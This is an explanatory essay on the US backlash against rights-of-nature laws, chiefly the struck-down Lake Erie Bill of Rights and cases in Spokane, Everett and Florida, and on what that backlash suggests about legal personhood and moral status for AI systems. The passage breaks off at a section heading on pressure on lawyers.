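# What the Rights-of-Nature Backlash Predicts About the Politics of AI Moral Status

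## What does it mean for a river or an AI system to be a legal person?

Rights-of-nature laws and court rulings give a river, an ecosystem or a species rights enforceable on its own behalf. Tamaqua, a borough in Pennsylvania, adopted the first municipal law of this kind in 2006, and Ecuador added such rights to its constitution in 2008. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, the animal-law scholar Matthew Liebman (2026) counts six countries, about seven tribal nations and roughly fifty US municipalities that have recognized rights of nature.

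In the United States these laws have provoked a backlash, meaning an organised political or legal reaction against a claim to new status. In 2020 a federal court struck down Toledo's law granting rights to Lake Erie, and Florida's legislature barred local governments from granting rights to nature. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 enacted nonpersonhood statutes, which forbid public bodies to treat listed entities as legal persons. Legislators were mainly worried about rivers and animals, but both lists also include artificial intelligence. The backlash against rights for nature has therefore already produced law about AI, and it offers some evidence of how a wider fight over the status of AI systems might go.

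### Legal person, standing and moral status

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own, such as a human being or a company. Standing is the right to bring a particular case to court, which in the US normally requires an injury of one's own. An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, which is an ethical question, not a legal one.

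A company is a legal person. It owns property, signs contracts and pays damages in its own name. An ordinary American river is not a legal person, but New Zealand has treated the Whanganui River as one since 2017. Courts in Connecticut, New York and Colorado have refused to recognise elephants as persons. No AI system is a legal person anywhere, unless one counts the robot Sophia, which Saudi Arabia announced as a citizen in 2017. The Saudi government never released any document to support the announcement, and Liebman thinks it was probably a publicity stunt.

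In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the leading American statement on standing, the U.S. Supreme Court majority held that whoever asks a court to review a government decision must "be himself among the injured". A radio station that loses business because regulators license a rival passes that test. Courts would not apply the test to a polluted river, because under current rules only a legal person can have standing. A landowner downstream may sue, but only for the landowner's own loss. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has gone to court on behalf of elephants and lost. If someone damages an AI system today, its owner is the one who can sue.

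The four compare differently on moral status. Few people think that a company matters for its own sake, apart from the people in it. The elephant has a strong claim because it can suffer. People disagree about rivers. Some hold that nature has value in itself, while others doubt that anything can be good or bad for a river. There is no agreement at all about AI systems, for reasons discussed below.

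So an entity can have legal personhood or moral status without the other. Companies are legal persons without much claim to moral status because legislatures have two kinds of reason for creating legal persons. In *Legal Personhood*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2023), following Simon Chesterman, separates intrinsic reasons (the entity deserves the status) from instrumental ones (the status is useful to somebody else). Companies are persons for instrumental reasons, as were the ships that admiralty courts proceeded against for offences their owners knew nothing about.

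A being can also matter a great deal without being a legal person. American courts before the Civil War treated enslaved people as property while punishing them as persons for their crimes. A legislature can also protect a being without making it a person, as it does with animal cruelty laws. So a nonpersonhood statute cannot settle whether an AI system can be wronged, and a court that let an AI system sign contracts would not be ruling that it is conscious.

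### The orthodox theory and the bundle theory

Most lawyers define a legal person by rights and duties. The American scholar John Chipman Gray gave the classic version in 1909, writing that a person in the technical legal sense is a subject of rights and duties, and that having either one is enough. Kurki calls this the orthodox view. On this view, the law can make almost anything a person, and an entity's mind or body matters only if lawmakers decide that it does.

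Courts do not always apply the theory as Gray meant it. In 2014 a New York appellate court rejected a claim made on behalf of a chimpanzee, reasoning that legal persons must bear duties as well as hold rights, and that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Critics pointed out that babies cannot bear duties either, yet the law treats them as persons.

Kurki's main objection to the orthodox view depends on what a right is. Under the will theory, holding a right means controlling someone else's duty, as a lender does who can either demand repayment or waive the debt. Infants cannot make such choices, so they would have no rights and, on the orthodox view, would not be persons, although every modern Western legal system treats them as persons. Under the interest theory, a being holds a right whenever someone else's duty serves its interests. Cruelty laws protect animals' interest in not suffering,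 so animals would already have rights and be persons on the orthodox view, but American judges have consistently ruled that animals are not persons.

Kurki's alternative, the bundle theory, treats personhood as a cluster of separate "incidents", much as lawyers treat ownership as a bundle of rights over a thing. Some incidents are passive, in that the holder need not do anything:

- protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity
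- the capacity to own property, and immunity from being property
- standing, the status of a victim in criminal law, and compensation for harm

The active incidents of legal personhood are making contracts, managing one's own affairs, and answering for one's crimes and debts. An adult of sound mind has both active and passive incidents, while an infant has only the passive ones. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood. Some US states let owners leave money in trust for a pet, which arguably gives the animal one incident, but the animal is still not a legal person.

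The orthodox view and the bundle theory can classify the same machine differently. A Virginia statute gives small delivery robots "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian" when they use a pavement. Read literally, this makes the robots legal persons on the orthodox view. Kurki doubts that they hold real rights, because Virginia's code also refers to the rights of bicycles. On the bundle theory, the robots fall well short of personhood. A driver who crushed one would presumably have to compensate its owner, not the robot.

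Kurki admits that the bundle theory is harder to explain and draws no sharp line between persons and nonpersons. It still seems the better tool for AI, where most serious proposals concern one or two incidents of personhood at a time. The choice of theory also affects what a ban on personhood forbids. If any right makes its holder a person, a state that bans personhood for AI may have ruled out even a welfare rule modelled on animal cruelty laws. Under the bundle theory, legislators could keep the ban and still grant single incidents.

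Scholars also disagree about whether lawmakers can make anything a legal person. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales think they can, and that an AI system becomes a legal person once a legislature, court or head of state decides that it is one. Kurki disagrees, arguing that nobody could explain what it would mean for a particular sip of coffee to hold rights. In Kurki's view, an entity must at least have interests for legal personhood to make sense, and whether a river has interests depends on one's worldview. For people who regard the Whanganui as a living and spiritual whole, it may well have them. On a secular view, the statute that made the river a legal person is still valid, but it might be better described as a way of managing the river. Ridicule of river rights therefore resembles a serious philosophical argument, though that argument would not obviously apply to an AI system with goals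 of its own.

### From Stone's article to Ecuador's constitution

Indigenous peoples in many parts of the world have long held nature in high regard in their law and custom. In Anglo-American law, the idea of legal rights for nature can be traced more definitely to *Should Trees Have Standing?* (Stone, 1972). According to the advocacy group Community Rights US, the law professor Christopher Stone wrote the article in haste, while a suit over a California valley was on its way to the Supreme Court. He was "quite seriously proposing" legal rights for forests, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. Every earlier extension of rights, whether to children, women, Black Americans or companies, had seemed odd or laughable beforehand, and Stone thought this one would too. He did not mean that nobody could cut down a tree, observing that people have rights and states still execute them.

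Stone set three tests for holding legal rights, beyond the basic requirement that some public body will review actions that threaten those rights. The holder can start legal proceedings, the court must take the holder's own injury into account, and any relief must benefit the holder. A stream failed all three. Suppose a polluter costs a hundred landowners downstream $100 a year each. Each may decide that suing is not worthwhile, and some may depend on the polluter for their living. Or suppose the polluter does $10,000 of damage to the stream each year but only $3,000 to the landowners who sue. If cleaning up costs more than $3,000, the polluter may prefer to pay the landowners and keep polluting, and none of the money repairs the stream. Stone proposed a guardian, like those courts appoint for people who can no longer manage their affairs. In a footnote, Stone suggested that readers could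 extend the analysis to "humanoids, computers, and so forth".

The suit concerned Mineral King, a valley in the Sierra Nevada where Walt Disney Enterprises planned a $35 million ski resort for 14,000 visitors a day. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, relied on its long-standing concern for such places and did not allege that its members used the valley. The justices held, four to three, that this concern was not enough to let it sue. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, citing Stone, and wanted the valley itself to be the plaintiff in a case named *Mineral King v. Morton*. He argued that ships and companies already appeared in court as parties, and that the people who hiked, fished or camped in a place could speak for it.

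Douglas's view has never become the federal rule, and one likely reason is that the majority required little of groups that want to sue. It accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife could count as an injury, and it left the club free to amend its complaint. If a group can sue because one of its members hikes in the valley, it has much less need for the valley itself to sue.

Tamaqua's ordinance came out of a different fight, in which companies were spreading sewage sludge from other states on local land and residents linked the deaths of two children to it, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. With help from the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, a group that campaigns for local self-government, the council passed a law declaring that "natural communities" and ecosystems were persons. Tamaqua Borough's *An Ordinance to Protect the Health, Safety, and General Welfare* (2006)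 also banned corporations from spreading sludge, set out to remove "constitutional powers from corporations within the borough", and recognised residents' right to defend ecosystems. It cited as its authority, among other things, the Declaration of Independence and an inherent right to self-government. The first American municipal law of this kind therefore attacked the legal status of companies as well as recognising nature as a person, which gave businesses a reason to resist it regardless of their views on nature's rights.

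Article 71 of Ecuador's constitution gives nature as a whole, or Pachamama, a right to "integral respect for its existence" and to the maintenance of its life cycles, but it does not call nature a person. The country's courts have since applied the article. New Zealand, by contrast, made one particular river a legal person, which can hold property as well as claim protection.

Whatever its form, a working law of this sort needs a substantive right, someone entitled to speak for the entity, and a remedy that benefits it, which correspond to Stone's tests. In 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, approved a ballot measure on the Snohomish River's watershed that has all three, as High Country News described in March 2025. The watershed has rights "to exist, regenerate and flourish", any resident of the city may sue to enforce them, and money from successful suits pays for restoration. Within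 months, local developers and business owners were challenging the measure in court.

### Two separate cases for AI

Advocates of legal status for AI make an ethical case and a practical one. They tend to support different parts of Kurki's bundle.

The ethical case starts from the possibility that some AI system is, or soon will be, conscious. If things can go badly for a system from its own point of view, its suffering counts. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that a non-negligible chance of this is reason enough to start taking such systems into account. Researchers disagree about whether machines can have experiences. Some argue that they cannot, at least in anything like their present form, while others cite the human brain as evidence that they could, and neither side has a test that the other accepts. Even if the ethical case succeeded, it would be hard to act on. Liebman points out that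 a programmer might create billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes. Giving them no protection could be an atrocity, but giving them votes could let whoever controls them decide elections. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that could produce such beings.

The ethical case primarily supports the passive incidents of legal personhood, which are protection from harm and someone with the power to enforce it. The ethical case is also the closer parallel to the argument for animals and the argument that rivers have value in themselves.

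The practical case for AI legal personhood rests on accountability and doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious. If an autonomous agent causes a loss that its developer did not intend and its user could not foresee, a court may struggle to find any human or company at fault. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed letting advanced systems own property and make contracts, so that the legal system can hold them to account. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary opposing the new state bans, adds that an agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a judge who could take these away would have some influence over its conduct.

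Companies obey many laws without being conscious, but they are an imperfect comparison for AI systems, because fines on a company work through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. The AI Frontiers commentary concedes this but answers that an AI agent would by definition have goals of its own. That may be right, but nobody has shown that legal penalties change how such a system behaves, and the commentary calls the overall effect unclear.

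There are objections to personhood even if the incentives work. It could shield the developer, who would say the AI system was responsible, much as companies now shield their owners. A system that can own things could also amass wealth and influence to the detriment of humans. And there are more conventional ways to compensate victims, including strict liability (where the maker pays without proof of fault), compulsory insurance and no-fault compensation funds. AI Frontiers does not support personhood for today's large language models, but it objects to a blanket ban because that would close off choices about more capable agents.

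A legislature persuaded by the practical case could stop well short of full personhood. Kurki describes arrangements in which an AI system has its own assets but its owner can cancel its contracts, or in which it is liable for some harms and its operator for the rest. These arrangements give the system active incidents, mostly duties and powers, and could do so without giving it any protection. The sanctions Kurki lists for a lawbreaking AI system include forced labour, reprogramming and destruction. Under the ethical case, the law should protect the system from these if it turns out to be conscious.

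## What happened to the Lake Erie Bill of Rights?

The best-known American attempt to give nature rights grew out of a drinking water emergency in Toledo, Ohio. On Saturday 2 August 2014, the city told everyone on its water system not to drink from the tap because its treated water, drawn from Lake Erie, contained microcystin, a toxin produced by blue-green algae. The warning lasted until Monday evening. Nearly half a million people were without safe tap water, according to Kilbert's *Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020).

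Kenneth Kilbert, a law professor at the University of Toledo, traces the problem to a gap in the law. The algae feed on phosphorus, and most of the phosphorus entering the lake washes off Ohio farmland in manure and fertiliser. The federal Clean Water Act requires permits for discharges from sewage works, which now contribute less than a tenth of the phosphorus, but it exempts rainwater running off fields and leaves that to the states. Ohio relied mainly on paying farmers to take voluntary measures. In 2015 it restricted when farmers in the lake's western basin could spread manure and fertiliser, and in 2018 its environmental agency acknowledged that the mostly voluntary approach was not making enough progress.

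### The vote

After the crisis, residents formed Toledoans for Safe Water. They asked the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF), which had earlier helped Tamaqua with its ordinance, to help draft a bill of rights for the lake (CELDF, *Voting rights and Lake Erie disregarded as justices dispute technicalities*, 2018). More than 10,000 people signed a petition to add it to the city's charter, in effect Toledo's local constitution.

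Local officials raised legal objections to the proposal early. In August 2018 the Lucas County Board of Elections voted 4–0 to keep it off the ballot, after the board's lawyers advised that a city cannot create a new ground for suing or give a state court the power to hear such suits. The Supreme Court of Ohio declined to overrule the board in *State ex rel. Twitchell v. Saferin* (2018). Toledo's city council then ordered a vote itself, and in January 2019 the same court held that an elections board cannot block a charter amendment over its content once a council has ordered a vote on it. Two board members had let the measure through while saying they thought it unconstitutional, according to Justia's summary of *State ex rel. Abernathy v. Lucas County Board of Elections*.

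Toledo City Paper's *Lake Erie*, a local account sympathetic to the measure, reports that opponents, chiefly the oil company BP, spent about $300,000 against the campaigners' $6,000. The measure still passed on 26 February 2019, by 9,867 votes to 6,211, or 61 percent. Michigan Public's *Toledo gives Lake Erie legal rights according to its city charter* (2019) put turnout at 8.9 percent, so roughly one registered voter in eighteen voted for it.

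The amendment gave the lake and its watershed a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". It also gave the people of Toledo rights to a clean and healthy environment and to local self-government. Under the City of Toledo's *Section 256. Enforcement* (2019), any resident could sue in the county court in the lake's name. Damages would equal the cost of restoring the lake, and the city could spend them only on that restoration. These provisions meet all three of Stone's tests for holding a legal right.

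The amendment went much further than Stone. Any business or government that violated it committed an offence, and each day of violation counted as a separate offence. Violators were strictly liable for harm they did to the lake "in or from any jurisdiction". A state or federal permit was no defence, and state laws applied in Toledo only where they did not conflict with the amendment.

### A year in federal court

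The morning after the vote, Drewes Farms Partnership sued the city in federal court. The family business grows corn, soybeans, wheat and alfalfa in four counties, all on land that drains into Lake Erie. Drewes Farms Partnership's *Complaint* (2019) argued that the farm could not survive without fertiliser and could never guarantee that none of it would reach the lake. It alleged violations of free speech, equal protection and due process, and claimed that Toledo had intruded on state and federal powers.

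Within three weeks the city agreed not to enforce the amendment while the case continued. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2019) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio took effect on 18 March, about five days after the county certified the vote. Toledo had not started legal action against anyone by then and never got another chance.

In May the judge, Jack Zouhary, let the State of Ohio join the case on the farm's side. He refused to let Toledoans for Safe Water join on the city's. According to the court's *Order Denying Motion to Intervene* (2019), campaigning for a law does not give a group a legal interest in defending it, and the members shared their right to sue polluters with every other resident. The group also wanted to argue for rights of nature, which Zouhary called "a concept not recognized in United States jurisprudence". He preferred to spend the time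 on arguments more likely to settle the case.

The same motion asked him to admit the "Lake Erie Ecosystem" as a party. He called this meritless because the amendment let the lake sue only in the county court. He cited Justice Douglas's dissent in the Mineral King case, but thought that a trial judge, who has to follow Congress and the higher courts, should not "take that leap".

The lake's advocates could therefore take part only by filing a written brief, and the city's lawyers defended the amendment alone. They seem to have tried, since the campaigners' own attorney told The Toledo Blade (2020) that the city had done a good job.

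In July 2019, before the federal court had ruled, Ohio's legislature used a clause in a 2,600-page budget bill to deny nature standing in the state's courts of common pleas and bar anyone from suing there on nature's behalf. The charter amendment allowed the lake to sue in those courts, so the clause would have blocked such suits even if Toledo had won in federal court.

### How the judge reached his ruling

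Zouhary struck down the whole amendment on 27 February 2020, in the eight-page *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020).

The judge first had to decide whether the farm and the state could sue at all, since nobody had enforced the amendment against either of them. A plaintiff in federal court needs an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could cure. A likely target of a law can sue before being prosecuted if there is a substantial risk of prosecution. The farm spread fertiliser in the watershed, which arguably infringed the lake's rights, and the risk of a lawsuit was particularly high because any resident could bring one. Ohio had an injury "at least on paper", because the amendment invalidated conflicting state laws and permits within Toledo.

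Advocates of rights of nature generally want many people to be able to enforce them. In this case, the broad enforcement clause helped the farm sue before anyone had used the clause.

The judge then turned to the vagueness doctrine, which follows from the constitutional right to due process. A law is void for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at what it forbids. Courts strike down such laws mainly because they can trap people who had no fair warning and let prosecutors, judges and juries enforce them arbitrarily. Courts apply the test more strictly to laws that impose criminal penalties or strict liability, and Toledo's amendment did both.

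Zouhary compared the amendment with local laws that other courts had struck down:

- a Cincinnati ban on gathering on pavements "in a manner annoying to persons passing by"
- a Michigan township's rule that boat owners could keep water free of ice only within a "reasonable radius"
- a Columbus ban on named guns and on other models with "slight modifications"

He found the lake's right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" even less clear than these. The amendment contained no definitions, so a jury would have had no guidance on what infringed the right. Catching fish, pulling up weeds, irrigating a field or driving a petrol car might all infringe it. So might removing an invasive species, which many people would regard as helping the lake. The right to a clean and healthy environment failed too, because people disagree about what is clean. Zouhary thought the drafters had avoided the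 hard choice of how to balance environmental protection against economic activity. He considered the environmental rights void "under even the most forgiving standard".

Many valid laws are no more precise than Toledo's amendment. American constitutions protect "due process" itself, and judges have spent generations working out what that means. Ecuador's courts have applied a right of nature that is about as broad as Toledo's. But American constitutional rights mainly restrain governments, and courts can develop them case by case without punishing anyone for guessing wrong about their meaning. Toledo's amendment exposed private businesses to fines before any court or agency had explained what it prohibited. The concern about fines seems to be the stronger part of the vagueness ruling, and it would apply with less force to a law that offered only court orders against future harm.

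The right to local self-government largely restated Ohio's constitution, which already lets cities run their own affairs, but it added a penalty. A business or government that violated the right would pay the maximum fine that state law allowed "for that violation". State law sets no such fine, because violating self-government is not a state offence. The clause also promised a government that protects residents' "human, civil, and collective rights" without saying which rights. Zouhary called it "an aspirational statement, not a rule of law".

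The amendment had a severability clause, under which a court should keep the valid parts of a law if it strikes down others. Ohio courts do this only if the surviving parts make sense on their own. Without the three rights, there was nothing left to enforce. The city asked the judge to save at least the preamble, but he replied that it created no legal obligations and so contained nothing to invalidate.

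Zouhary added, though he did not need to, that several other provisions failed for separate reasons, and he gave one example. Ohio's constitution gives cities power over their internal affairs. Lake Erie borders four states and two countries, so its health is not an internal affair of Toledo, and a city law to protect it is generally void if it conflicts with state law. This is a form of preemption, in which a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to legislate on a subject. Toledo's amendment tried to do the reverse and invalidate state law, which Zouhary called "a textbook example of what municipal government cannot do".

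### A farmer forty miles away

The two grounds are easier to see from a farmer's position. Suppose a partnership like Drewes Farms, also based about 40 miles southwest of Toledo, wants to fertilise a cornfield in April 2019, and the court has not suspended the amendment.

The partners can find out what is expected of them from Ohio's rules and the standard guidance for farmers in the region. They need a certificate from the state's agriculture department, which means taking a training class and paying a fee. They should not spread fertilizer on frozen or snow-covered ground. They can work out how much phosphorus the crop needs by taking one soil sample for every 2.5 acres and applying a formula that three universities publish. If they follow all of this, they are within the law.

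The partners cannot find out from the amendment whether they would be breaking the law. It plainly covers them, because they are a business whose land drains into the lake. However careful they are, heavy rain will carry some phosphorus off the field, and the amendment sets no limit by weight, concentration or season. If any phosphorus infringes the lake's right to flourish, nearly every farm in the watershed is breaking the law. If only a harmful amount does, the partners have no way to tell how much of an algal bloom comes from one field among thousands. Their state certificate does not protect them. Taking care does not protect them either, because liability is strict. They could ask the city for an assurance, but it would not stop a resident from suing. If they rent land under the kind of lease that Drewes Farms described, they must maintain fertiliser levels, so they cannot safely stop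 fertilising either.

Zouhary thought that Toledo probably could pass a valid law against water pollution, and he pointed to Madison, Wisconsin, as an example. In 2004 Madison restricted fertilisers containing phosphorus within the city limits, and the ordinance survived a lawsuit from the pesticide industry's trade association. To tell whether a rule like Madison's applied to them, the partners would need to check only whether the product contains phosphorus and whether the field is in the city. The field is 40 miles away, so the rule would not affect them.

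Better drafting alone would therefore not have solved Toledo's problem. A clear and modest ordinance would have been lawful, but most of the phosphorus comes from farmland that the city has no power to regulate. Only Ohio or the federal government could set limits for those farms, and the campaigners had turned to the charter because neither had done so.

### What the judge did not decide

The order leaves open whether a lake can be a legal person. Kilbert points out in a footnote that the court's reason for invalidating the amendment was not that it gave Lake Erie enforceable rights. Zouhary came closest to the question in May 2019, when he refused to admit the lake as a party, but he based that refusal on the amendment's wording and the limits of a trial judge's role.

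He also did not mention the 2019 budget clause in his order. In Hall and Essman (2020), *Case watch*, two agricultural-law specialists at Ohio State University were surprised by how he decided the case, given that the legislature had already denied nature standing. The most likely explanation is that the clause did not bear on the dispute. It governs who may sue in Ohio's courts of common pleas, but here a farm was suing a city in federal court, and nobody was suing on the lake's behalf. The clause also leaves the fines in place, so the farm could still have been fined.

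Zouhary did not rule on the farm's claims about free speech and equal protection either, or on whether Toledo had interfered with foreign relations. The order is much narrower than its tone suggests. Its reasoning would not obviously invalidate a precise right that a city wrote for a pond within its own boundaries. The order is also weak evidence of how courts would receive a claim to status for an AI system, because its reasoning does not depend on what kind of thing a lake is.

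### The replies

CELDF responded the next day in *Judge Refuses to Acknowledge Lake Erie's Rights* (2020). Its Ohio organiser, Tish O'Dell, said that Zouhary should have used his position to begin interpreting the ideas that Toledo's voters had put forward. Broad rights usually do acquire their meaning this way, but her argument does not address the fines. CELDF also found it ironic that the judge had to explain how the farm and the state might each violate the lake's rights to show that they had standing, and then held that nobody could tell what would violate those rights. The two findings are compatible, because a law that might forbid almost anything gives almost everyone a reason to fear a lawsuit. Still, the judge's explanation of standing suggests that fertiliser run-off was a more obvious target of the law than catching fish or pulling up weeds.

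Markie Miller, who led the campaign, told The Toledo Blade that the measure was "not to be written off as poetry". She also said her group had put it on the ballot to expose a legal system that did not protect residents. By that standard the campaign had some success, since the vote drew worldwide coverage and Miller spoke at the United Nations.

Kilbert shares the campaigners' goal but finds it hard to fault the court. He thinks the amendment had defects beyond those the court identified, particularly its attempt to override federal permits, which reversed the usual ranking of federal, state and city law. In his view, the state's lawyers had reason to challenge the amendment, but Ohio says it holds the lake in trust for the public, and its agencies could have used their existing powers against farm run-off. He considers the legislature "perhaps the most blameworthy", because it banned every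 kind of rights-of-nature suit when it could have regulated the pollution.

Kilbert suggests that a sounder law might let any Toledo resident sue in the name of Lake Erie to stop a farm inside the city from operating without an approved plan for managing manure and fertiliser. Pittsburgh has a similar provision on natural gas extraction. Such a law would avoid both of Zouhary's objections but would not cover the farms that matter most. Kilbert concedes that it isn't clear what legal advantage such rights add to ordinary pollution law. Robertson (2020), in *Toledo's Doomed Lake Erie Bill of Rights*, describes the amendment as part of a wider trend of local bills of rights that lawyers generally think are unenforceable, and attributes their spread to frustration with existing environmental law.

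### What followed in Ohio

Toledo appealed on 27 March 2020 and withdrew the appeal on 5 May, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The city's law director blamed "budgetary constraints", according to Michigan Public's *Lake Erie Bill of Rights appeal dropped* (2020). As a result, no higher federal court has reviewed Zouhary's reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

A separate case lasted a little longer. In June 2019 three residents had sued Ohio in county court, seeking a declaration that the amendment was valid. The trial judge dismissed the case as a request for legal advice, but the Ohio Court of Appeals revived it in September 2020 in *Ferner v. State* (2020). The appeals judges held that a federal trial court's decision does not bind Ohio's courts. They also noted that the state had obtained a ruling on the amendment's validity in federal court and was now arguing that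 residents had no right to seek one. CELDF announced the decision under the optimistic headline *Court Breathes New Life into Lake Erie Bill of Rights Legal Fight* (2020), but the judges had decided only that the complaint stated a claim. They expected it to fail on the merits, and the residents acknowledged that the federal ruling had probably killed the amendment.

Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, responded to Zouhary's order by saying "Let's save Lake Erie – but do it legally", according to *Federal Judge Invalidates Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020). The Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group, had already filed a conventional lawsuit in 2019. It sued the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over Ohio's failure to set a cap on the phosphorus entering the lake's western end, as Press Publications' *Activists say* reported. According to the *Ohio EPA Consent Decree*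 (2023), filed in federal court, the court refused to dismiss the suit in November 2019, and Ohio gave high priority to setting a cap in February 2020, two weeks before the Toledo ruling. Ohio then began work on a cap for the Maumee River's watershed, and Toledo took part in the mediation.

The EPA has since approved a cap, and Toledo has gone back to court. The city, Lucas County and the Environmental Law and Policy Center argue that the approval was unlawful because the plan does not hold factory farms accountable for their share of the pollution. They rely on the Clean Water Act, so their case does not require the lake to be a legal person. According to Food & Water Watch's *Suing EPA to Get Factory Farm Waste Out of Lake Erie* (2025), a federal judge has let that group and two other environmental organisations join the case but has refused requests from industry groups to join.

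## On what other grounds have US courts rejected claims for rivers and animals?

Judge Zouhary struck down Toledo's amendment mainly because it was vague, but courts elsewhere have mostly relied on other grounds. Judges in Washington State held that local voters lacked the power to give a river rights, and judges in Florida held that a state statute overrode such rights. In Colorado and Pennsylvania, lawyers who argued for rivers and watersheds faced financial penalties. Courts hearing cases about elephants have mostly said that legislatures should decide whether the animals have rights, and some legislatures have forbidden courts to consider the question.

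### Laws beyond the power of local voters

In 2013 the campaign group Envision Spokane collected enough signatures to put a "Community Bill of Rights" before voters in Spokane, Washington. The measure would have given the Spokane River a right to "exist and flourish", including enough water for native fish, and let residents enforce that right. It would also have given neighbourhoods a vote on large developments, extended the Bill of Rights to private workplaces, and stripped the legal rights of any corporation that violated the new charter provisions. Like Tamaqua's ordinance, it threatened a wide range of businesses. Spokane County, a utility company, associations of builders and estate agents, and several residents sued to keep it off the ballot.

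A trial judge agreed with the challengers. The state's Court of Appeals reversed her, holding that they lacked standing, and in February 2016 the Washington Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeals. Justice Owens (2016), in *Spokane Entrepreneurial Ctr. v. Spokane Moves to Amend*, wrote that the challengers only had to show that the measure would harm them if it passed. The utility, Avista, stores water in a lake upstream that might otherwise flow into the river, and the county runs a sewage plant on the river. Both use the water under existing state and federal law, so new rights for the river could harm them. The Spokane challengers could therefore sue before anyone had voted on the measure, even earlier than the farm in the Toledo case, which could sue before anyone had enforced the law.

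The justices then considered whether local voters had the power to pass the measure. Washington's constitution guarantees a right to propose statewide laws by petition, but local petitions exist only because state statutes let cities allow them. Courts therefore keep local initiatives within narrow limits, and voters cannot use them to manage the details of an existing programme, exercise a power the legislature gave specifically to the city council, or contradict state law. Owens found that the river's rights contradicted state law, which already determines who may use the Spokane's water. The trial judge had also noted that the measure dealt with an aquifer in Idaho, outside the city's authority.

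Under the justices' reasoning, the state legislature could grant the same rights, and voters could probably do so through a statewide initiative. The justices did not say that a river cannot hold rights.

Organisers in Everett, north of Seattle, confined their law to the city limits because conflicts of jurisdiction had helped to defeat Toledo's Lake Erie amendment in court, High Country News reported. Initiative 24-03, on the rights of the Snohomish River's watershed, passed in November 2024 by 56.7 percent to 43.3, according to My Everett News' *Everett Initiative Providing Legal Rights to Snohomish River Didn't Hold Up* (2025). One clause went further than most laws of this kind by barring defendants from relying on a lack of "full scientific certainty" once someone had shown a violation to be probable, as Beveridge & Diamond's *City in Washington Votes to Grant Local River Legally Enforceable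 Right* points out.

The Master Builders Association of King and Snohomish Counties (MBAKS) sued in January 2025, together with local developers and a concrete producers' association. In its press release, *Initiative 24-03 Challenged* (2025), MBAKS objected to the lighter burden of proof and to the "undefined restoration activities" that the city would have to carry out with any damages. It also relied on the Spokane ruling.

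Everett was the defendant, but its lawyers agreed with the builders that the initiative was invalid. The city argued that it "undermines all of the efforts of the City to protect the environment", according to Built Green's *Judge, Homebuilders, and City of Everett Agree that Initiative 24-03 is Invalid* (2025), an account from the builders' side. City officials had put the initiative on the ballot only because state law bars them from judging a petition's content when deciding whether it qualifies. Standing for Nature, the nonprofit that wrote the initiative, had to defend it at a hearing in October 2025. In Toledo, by contrast, the city defended the amendment and the judge kept the campaigners out of the case.

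On 19 November 2025 Judge Jennifer Langbehn of the county's Superior Court declared the initiative invalid. She called its provisions "directly contrary to the water rights system established by the State", a phrase from Owens's opinion. The builders' lawyer told The Herald that the result had not surprised his side (*Judge invalidates legal rights for Snohomish River approved by voters*, 2025). The organisers' precaution about city limits did not help, because state water law also applies inside Everett.

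Standing for Nature said it would appeal. In KUOW's *Can a watershed have legal rights?*, its attorney, Rachel Kurtz-McAlaine, complained that residents must once again prove a personal injury before they can act for the river, and that the judge had not engaged with the core legal issues. The second criticism is fair, since the ruling does not address whether a watershed can hold rights, but a trial judge has little room to depart from the state's highest court. An appeal would have to show that Everett's measure differs from Spokane's. That may be difficult because the campaign described its ordinance as "intentionally broad in its scope", according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, and a broader right is more likely to conflict with some state rule.

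### Florida's waterways

In 2020, Florida's legislature barred local governments from granting rights to nature. A few months later, 89 percent of voters in Orange County, which includes Orlando, approved a charter amendment granting such rights. Most seemed unaware that the state had already overridden it, according to Inside Climate News' *Two Lakes, Two Streams and a Marsh Filed a Lawsuit in Florida*. The following year, a developer, Beachline South Residential, obtained a permit to dredge and fill wetlands for homes and businesses.

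The two lakes, two streams and marsh then sued the developer and the head of the state's environmental agency. Charles O'Neal, president of the campaign group Speak Up Wekiva, acted for them. The trial judge dismissed the case, and a state appeals court affirmed in January 2024. The charter gave water bodies a right "to exist, Flow, to be protected against Pollution", but Judge Wozniak (2024), in *Wilde Cypress Branch v. Hamilton*, held that the state statute preempted this right, which left the waterways with no legal claim. The judges also upheld the statute as constitutional, but gave almost no reasons for this in their three-page opinion. They did not consider whether a lake could be a plaintiff under a valid law, or whether the development would damage it.

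Campaigners in Titusville, a city on Florida's east coast, meanwhile proposed a charter amendment that gave a "right to clean water" to residents instead of to the water itself, though residents could sue in the water's name. Voters approved it overwhelmingly in 2022. Two weeks later, the city asked a court to declare that it need not add the amendment to its charter. The trial judge sided with the campaigners, but Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal reversed his decision in December 2024 in *City of Titusville v. Speak Up Titusville, Inc*.

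The second half of the Florida statute, which was decisive here, stops local governments from giving people "any specific rights relating to the natural environment" that general state law or the state constitution does not already authorise. The campaigners pointed out that state law already lets citizens sue to enforce pollution rules. The judges replied that being able to enforce a rule is different from having a right to unpolluted water, and that existing law does not offer damages to restore the water. They acknowledged the amendment's popularity and its "admirable" aims but said they had no power to alter what the legislature had enacted.

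Titusville's defeat suggests that the dispute was about more than the strangeness of giving a lake rights, because the state's ban also covered a human right to clean water. A statewide constitutional amendment would still avoid the ban, since the statute exempts rights granted by the constitution.

In both Everett and Titusville, the city government argued in court against a measure that its own voters had passed. Local majority support therefore helps such a law less than it might seem to, at least when city officials did not want it.

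### Pressure on the lawyers

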